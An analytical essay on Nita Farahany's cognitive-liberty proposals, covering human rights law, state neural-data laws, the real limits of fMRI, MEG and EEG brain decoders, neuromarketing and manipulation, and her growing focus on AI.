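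It is also unclear which right applies. Farahany answered Carroll in terms of mental privacy, but a scan for future murderers would presumably look for an intention to kill, and intentions are the kind of complex thought that she wanted freedom of thought to protect absolutely. Under her scheme, police could never use a scan that read someone's plan to commit a murder, but they might use one that detected an automatic reaction, such as recognising a photograph of the bomb. That is a real distinction, but she didn't draw it for Carroll, and she blurred it two days later when she told Jashinsky, while explaining Mill, that all rights are relative. It may also be hard to apply. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that brain implants can reach preconscious thought, which could count as either complex thought or an automatic reaction.

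Her reply to Carroll leaves mental privacy without a clear limit. She didn't say who would decide, how much evidence would be enough, or what the state could do with someone who hadn't yet done anything. Human rights law has a stricter version of her test, which requires an intrusion on privacy to have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Judges know how to apply that test, but they do so case by case, so a suspect in a police station would have little idea in advance what the police were allowed to do. The Indian Supreme Court's ruling against compulsory tests is much clearer, and the court reached it without creating a new right.

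### The route through the Human Rights Committee

Farahany wanted to establish cognitive liberty without negotiating a new treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 countries have joined, already protects privacy and freedom of thought. The UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of 18 independent experts, oversees the covenant and publishes "general comments" that explain its articles.

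Farahany told Carroll that the Committee should write a comment interpreting the existing rights to include all three parts of cognitive liberty. Freedom of thought, for example, has mostly protected religious belief, and the comment would extend it well beyond that. Governments and companies would then need to justify an exception whenever they wanted someone's brain data. The countries wouldn't have to vote, because they had already signed the treaty.

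Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, had called for a broader reading of freedom of thought in October 2021. Farahany had worked with him on his report and had also presented her idea to the Committee.

Mental privacy is the easiest part of the proposal to support under the treaty, which forbids arbitrary interference with privacy and makes no exception for the brain. Freedom of thought is also promising, since the Committee said in 1993 that the treaty allows no limits on it. Individual self-determination is much harder to support, because the treaty gives that right to "all peoples" and the Committee has refused to hear complaints from individuals under it.

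Farahany also gave two accounts of what the Committee would be doing. She told Carroll it could say that cognitive liberty was obviously already part of existing human rights. But she told Jashinsky that she had struggled over whether it followed from the three older rights or was a new one, and had discussed this with Laurence Helfer, a Duke colleague who sits on the Committee and had co-written an argument for a new right for people who are actually innocent. She decided that cognitive liberty should also be a new right, partly because naming it would help to change social norms. It may do that, but calling the right new makes the legal route harder. Experts can tell a government what it agreed to in a treaty, but the government can reply that it never agreed to a new right.

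More basically, Carroll doubted that the United States would enact vast new privacy rights, especially if they got in the way of companies making money. "That might be right," Farahany said. But she noted that Biden's State of the Union address had suggested growing support in both parties for privacy legislation, and she thought brains in particular were a bipartisan issue. She couldn't imagine anyone on the left or the right wanting governments and corporations to have unfettered access to their thoughts, and joked that politicians could never run for office if voters had such access to theirs.

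She also told him that the country didn't have to wait for a divided Congress, because it had signed up to these human rights and they "already" bound corporations. This was too optimistic. The treaty binds governments, which are supposed to protect people from companies. When the United States ratified it in 1992, it declared that these rights were not self-executing, so Americans can't enforce them in court unless Congress passes a law, and a general comment wouldn't change that.

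### What governments have adopted

The Human Rights Committee has not issued the general comment Farahany wanted. Its comment on privacy dates from 1988 and its comment on freedom of thought from 1993.

She has had more success at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In November 2025 its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject. Farahany co-chaired the expert group that drafted it. While governments were still negotiating the text, she told the audience at Stanford Law School that it incorporated her framework. The recommendation calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. But it isn't binding, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

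Colorado and California added neural data to their state privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Farahany was right that the subject could attract both parties. Colorado's bill passed the state House by 61 votes to 1 and the Senate unanimously, and Montana's law passed a Republican legislature.

But the first two laws disappointed her. She said at Stanford that they single out data from neurotechnology, which burdens research on it, while leaving companies free to infer people's mental states by other means. California's law exempts inferences from non-neural data such as eye tracking, and she thought technology companies had lobbied for that exemption. Greely gave the example of a start-up that tried to tell whether users were depressed or manic from how they swiped and clicked on their phones. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model legislation for the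 states, has set up a committee to study mental privacy more broadly. The state laws are also aimed at companies, and none of them would settle whether the police can compel a suspect to take a recognition test.

Events in Washington have supported Carroll's doubt more than Farahany's optimism. In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, all Democrats, proposed the MIND Act, a bill on neural data. The bill would mainly require the Federal Trade Commission to study the problem, and Congress has not passed it.

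Farahany has since told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that companies would change their business models only under pressure from both laws and consumers. She noted that Meta keeps the data from its wristband on the device for now, but warned that this was a term of service and "could quickly change".

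## Mind reading, AI and manipulation in the later talks and podcasts, to December 2023

Farahany had linked brain sensors to AI from the start of the tour. For South by Southwest, the festival in Austin, Texas, she proposed a panel with Preet Bharara, the former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The pitch, in SXSW's *Will AI Revolutionize or Wreck Criminal Justice?* (2023), paired police interrogation of suspects' brains with the software courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Both can look objective despite hidden biases.

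At TED2023 in April, Farahany talked more about illness, saying that 55 million people have dementia and more than 300 million have depression. She said data from everyday sensors could help researchers, but only if people could share it without fear of misuse. She warned that Entertech, a Hangzhou company, had already collected millions of recordings from people sleeping, working and racing mind-controlled cars, and had partnered with other firms to share and analyse them.

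She explained on NPR's TED Radio Hour in early 2024 why she personally wanted both the treatments and the privacy. Her second daughter died in 2017 from complications of RSV, a respiratory virus, and Farahany developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately revisit the memory, helped her but was very painful. She would have chosen decoded neurofeedback "in a heartbeat". In that treatment, an fMRI scanner maps a patient's brain activity during the memory, and the patient then plays a game that reactivates the same pattern and links it to something more pleasant. But she told the TED audience that she would never have wanted companies to share or sell the data from her recovery.

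Aspen Ideas to Go released her Aspen talk as a podcast episode, *Who Can Track and Hack Our Brains?* (2023), on 19 October. Aspen Ideas promoted it by asking whether searching a brain is an unreasonable search, a question familiar from the launch.

### From "not mind reading" to "mind reading"

In March, Farahany told Carroll in Mindscape's *Nita Farahany on Ethics, Law, and Neurotechnology* (2023) that sensors on the skin were unlikely to decode inner dialogue. In April she told Isaacson on PBS that these were not mind-reading devices. In December she told Rodriguez on 80,000 Hours about an experiment that had decoded "whole paragraphs" of what people were imagining or thinking, with "like 80%-plus" accuracy, and said "that's mind reading, right?"

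Farahany overstated what the fMRI scanner had done in the experiment, but she didn't exactly contradict her spring remarks, which were about wearables. She told Rodriguez that fMRI meant a giant scanner.

Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published the experiment on 1 May, about two weeks after the PBS interview. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after neurons fire. A storyteller can say 20 words in that time, so each image blurs many words together and individual words can't be read directly from it.

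The researchers instead used the 16 hours of recordings to build a model of each person that predicted how their brain would respond to a given phrase. The person then listened to a new story, and GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, suggested words that might come next. For each suggestion, the software predicted a brain response and compared it with the actual scan. It kept the best matches and repeated the process with further suggestions, gradually building up a text.

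A language model supplied the words, so the output reads like English even when it is wrong. Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, told the Science Media Centre, which gathers expert comment for journalists, that the language model could "mask" the slowness of fMRI quite well. He also noted "quite a lot of errors". When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The meaning is impressively close, but the decoder changed who the sentence is about, an error that would matter a good deal if police used the output as evidence.

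The 80% figure comes from BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, on one test story of 1,839 words, according to an editor's note in the 80,000 Hours transcript. It doesn't mean that the decoder recovered four words out of five. To calculate BERTScore, software turns every word into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context, matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, and averages the similarities. "We were busy" can get credit for matching "we had a lot of work", although the two share only one word.

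Any two passages of ordinary English look fairly similar by BERTScore, the measure behind Farahany's 80%. When the Texas team had GPT-1 write text without any brain data, it scored about 0.79, while the decoder scored about 0.81. The brain data did improve the score, but most of the 80% was available without it. The decoder's error rate, counting wrong, missing and added words, was above 90%. *Open-vocabulary Auditory Neural Decoding Using fMRI-prompted LLM* (2024) reports a similar gap in a text-to-text test, which scored about 0.82 on BERTScore but only about 0.2 on a measure of shared words.

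Participants were also listening to the test story, not imagining it. To test imagined speech, the researchers asked them to tell one of five short stories in their heads, and could identify which one from the decoder's output. Goebel called this part of the study exploratory and not very convincing.

The decoder required cooperation too. A decoder trained on one person's brain failed on another's, and participants could defeat one trained on them by naming animals or silently telling themselves a different story. Goebel thought it "virtually impossible" to use the method on someone secretly. In 2025 Tang and Huth used silent films to cut the training for a new person to about an hour, but that person still had to lie in a scanner and pay attention. Farahany didn't mention these limits to Rodriguez. They matter for her argument because people scanned by an employer or the police would have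 good reason to resist.

Farahany told Rodriguez that the approach had worked on "synthetic data" for a portable system that uses near-infrared light. The researchers had blurred their scanner recordings to imitate such a device and hadn't tested a real one. She nevertheless said she wouldn't be surprised if employers could decode more complex thoughts within a few years.

She also described a University of Washington game in which three people cooperated through their brains. Two "senders" could see a whole Tetris-like board and decided whether to rotate a falling piece. A third player, who couldn't see the bottom of the board, received their answer as a flash of light produced by stimulating the visual part of the brain. The teams got more than 80% of the rotations right. Farahany compared it to Morse code, which is roughly fair because only a yes or no passed between them. The senders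 answered by staring at one of two lights flickering at different speeds, which EEG picks up easily, so the answer wasn't read directly from their thoughts.

### What decoders can do in 2026

Reported accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) distinguishes three tasks: picking the right answer from a list, transcribing exact words, and reconstructing the meaning. A good score on the first is weak evidence of ability at the other two.

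Much of the recent progress without surgery has come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the tiny magnetic fields that brain activity produces. MEG is far faster than fMRI, but the usual machines are large and sit in shielded rooms. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used MEG and EEG recordings from 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. Their system outperformed earlier ones and could identify words missing from its training data. It did better with MEG than EEG, and better with reading than listening. The results kept improving with more training data, which gives some support to Farahany's expectation that decoding would advance quickly.

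In 2025, Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta compared MEG and EEG by having 35 volunteers type sentences from memory and using software to predict the text from their brain activity. The software got about a third of the characters wrong with MEG and about two-thirds wrong with EEG. Typing makes the prediction somewhat easier, because the brain is sending commands to the fingers.

MEG still can't transcribe whatever someone is thinking. *Technical Report MEG2text* (November 2026) addresses a test based on more than 100 hours of recordings made during speech listening. The software is given the moment a word began and has to rank that word among 50 candidates. A retrained version of an earlier system never ranked some words in the top ten.

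The evidence for EEG, the method in Farahany's earbuds, is weaker. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review published in September, says that claims of decoding unrestricted text from EEG remain disputed. Apparent successes may come from a language model predicting likely words or from software memorising its examples. Some tests also give the system the correct previous words at each step, which makes the next word much easier to predict.

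Inner speech is even harder to decode. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes an experiment from 2025 in which one volunteer read or imagined five words. Software identified the words 30 to 40% of the time during silent reading, compared with 20% for guessing. Results for inner speech in this line of research are much worse. Even the reading result came mainly from the visual cortex, so the software may have picked up what the word looked like on the screen. The recordings were also made in a laboratory, not with headphones in everyday use. These findings therefore support Farahany's caution to Carroll in March more than her excitement in December.

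Surgical implants can do much more. In 2025, Stanford researchers decoded imagined sentences from people with paralysis with up to 74% accuracy. They also let one participant lock the system with an imagined password so it wouldn't transcribe private thoughts.

### Persuasion and manipulation

On PBS, Isaacson objected that advertising has always tried to influence people's minds. Farahany's answer depends on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. In an interview that proto.life published in December, she said regulators should go after practices "designed to induce compulsion and cause harm". In *Protecting Our Freedom of Thought with Nita Farahany* (2023), an August episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, she had offered "freedom of action" as an update to free will. In her view, nobody can escape influence, but people should still be able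 to act on what they want.

Most neuromarketing is on the acceptable side of that line. A company might show volunteers in EEG caps several versions of an advertisement and broadcast the one that gets the best response, but viewers can still ignore it. IKEA, which wanted to stop people reselling its rugs on eBay, used a brain test for rug buyers that Farahany told TED Radio Hour was "clearly a marketing gimmick". It bothered her that such stunts make it feel normal to hand over brain data.

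Wearables would let advertisers measure each customer continuously. Farahany asked Rodriguez to imagine unlocking a phone by singing a song in her head, which could make a secure password because each brain responds a little differently. If the sensors stayed on afterwards, a company could see whether the next political advertisement provoked curiosity or disgust. On TED Radio Hour, Farahany accepted that algorithms already shape people, but said brain data would allow it "so much more precisely". Her point about precision answers Isaacson better than the word "manipulation" alone, since a television commercial can't change in response to a viewer's disgust. But it is still a forecast, and a platform that already tracks what someone clicks, watches and buys may learn very little more from a noisy EEG.

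Dream incubation, another example in her book, is a harder case for her test. In 2021 the brewer Molson Coors invited people to watch a short film before bed and play a soundtrack overnight, hoping they would dream about its beer. This is creepier than a billboard because a sleeping person can't question an advertisement. But if manipulation requires both compulsion and harm, the campaign probably doesn't qualify, because the participants had volunteered and a dream about beer doesn't obviously compel or harm anyone.

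The word "designed" causes a similar problem with social media. Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said in the joint proto.life interview with Farahany that most of the terrible effects came from companies pursuing advertising, not from bad actors. Such a company could say it designed its feed to hold attention and never intended the damage. Farahany thought feeds of 15-second videos were already among the worst offenders, citing research on how strongly the brain's reward system responds to personalised recommendations. Her test would need to cover companies that know their products cause harm and continue anyway.

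A device that stimulates the brain could bypass persuasion. At the Royal Society in London, a man had put headphones on Farahany that gave her vertigo within seconds. She told Rodriguez about a woman with severe depression whose implant detected the pattern of brain activity behind her worst symptoms and interrupted it. Farahany wondered whether someone might hack a headset to disrupt other thoughts. But she worried far more about consumer gadgets than implants, because regulators watch implants closely and the people who get them can benefit so much.

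The Center for Humane Technology lists five levels at which she wanted change: international law, national laws for particular settings, the design of research, the design of commercial products, and people's own awareness of manipulation. By December she was emphasizing money much more. She told Rodriguez that no liability scheme would be enough to change the big technology companies while they depended on advertising revenue, so they would also need large investments to make a different business profitable.

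Farahany offered OpenBCI, a Brooklyn maker of brain-sensing headsets, as a hopeful example. The company had asked her to become an adviser, and she liked its plan to keep users' data on their devices. TED Radio Hour also interviewed its founder, Conor Russomanno, who wanted users to have complete control over their data and looked forward to computers that could amplify or suppress their feelings. Keeping the data private would stop advertisers from using it, but a computer that adjusts users' moods could still undermine the self-determination Farahany wanted to protect.

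### A listener who didn't much mind

Rodriguez was a useful interviewer for Farahany because she found the benefits attractive and wasn't very worried about privacy. She thought a brain password sounded safer than a password manager. "Who cares if they know my reaction to a song?" she said, though she could imagine the technology gradually picking up more than that.

Farahany said she was fine with people giving up their mental privacy if they understood what they were choosing. She asked whether Rodriguez ever told white lies, such as praising a partner's new shirt, and Rodriguez said yes. She then brought up people who are ashamed of an instant racial bias and are working to overcome it, and young people whose reactions to advertisements might reveal their sexual orientation before they were ready to tell anyone.

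The shirt example helps a relaxed listener see the point, but embarrassment alone is a weak reason for a human right. The teenager is a much stronger case, because the wrong parent or government could seriously harm them. That example also shows why Rodriguez's indifference can't settle the matter for other people. If most people leave their sensors on, those who switch them off may seem to have something to hide. In her reply, Farahany mostly invited Rodriguez to think about her own secrets and didn't make this broader argument.

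Rodriguez also wondered what brain data would do to relationships. Farahany thought a couple who demanded that data from each other would already be in trouble, but she liked the idea of sharing a full thought with someone close to her.

They disagreed less about enhancement. Some evidence supports the *New York Review of Books* critic who doubted that enhancers work. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues found that healthy volunteers taking supposed smart drugs put more effort into difficult puzzles but used it less effectively. Farahany, who was defending enhancement on principle, told Rodriguez that she understood the worry about coercion, where students take a drug only because their classmates do, but didn't think a ban would solve it. Life isn't a "zero sum game", she said, so one person's enhancement needn't take an opportunity from anyone else. That is true of learning a language,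 but less true of an exam graded on a curve or a job that only one applicant can get.

### The turn to AI

ChatGPT came out a few months before the book, and Farahany asked leading researchers what it would mean for decoding speech from the brain. They expected rapid progress. In her April conversation for Duke Law Magazine, she called the "closed loop" between generative AI and brain devices chilling. On 16 November she spoke at the University at Buffalo with Nicholas Thompson, who had been her moderator at Davos. *Distinguished speakers delve into implications of AI* (Whitcher-Gentzke, 2023) describes their discussion of AI's promise and its unsettling implications.

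By the end of the year Farahany was arguing that AI, social media and neurotechnology needed one set of rules. She told proto.life that companies were making generative AI look and sound as human as possible, and that this plays on people's biases and makes them more likely to believe misinformation. Her interviewer asked whether combining the problems would give social media companies a break just as Congress was closing in on them. "Maybe not," she said, because their harms were among the most egregious and regulators would probably still go after them first.

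Farahany continued to discuss brain sensors. The TED AI Show's *Can AI read your mind?* (2024) opens with a scenario set in 2035, in which an office worker wearing company earbuds reviews months of brain data, much as the woman in the Davos cartoon did. But a chatbot can change how people think without measuring their brains, so her argument about chatbots doesn't depend on how well EEG works. Her next book, due in March 2027, is about AI's effect on human thinking.
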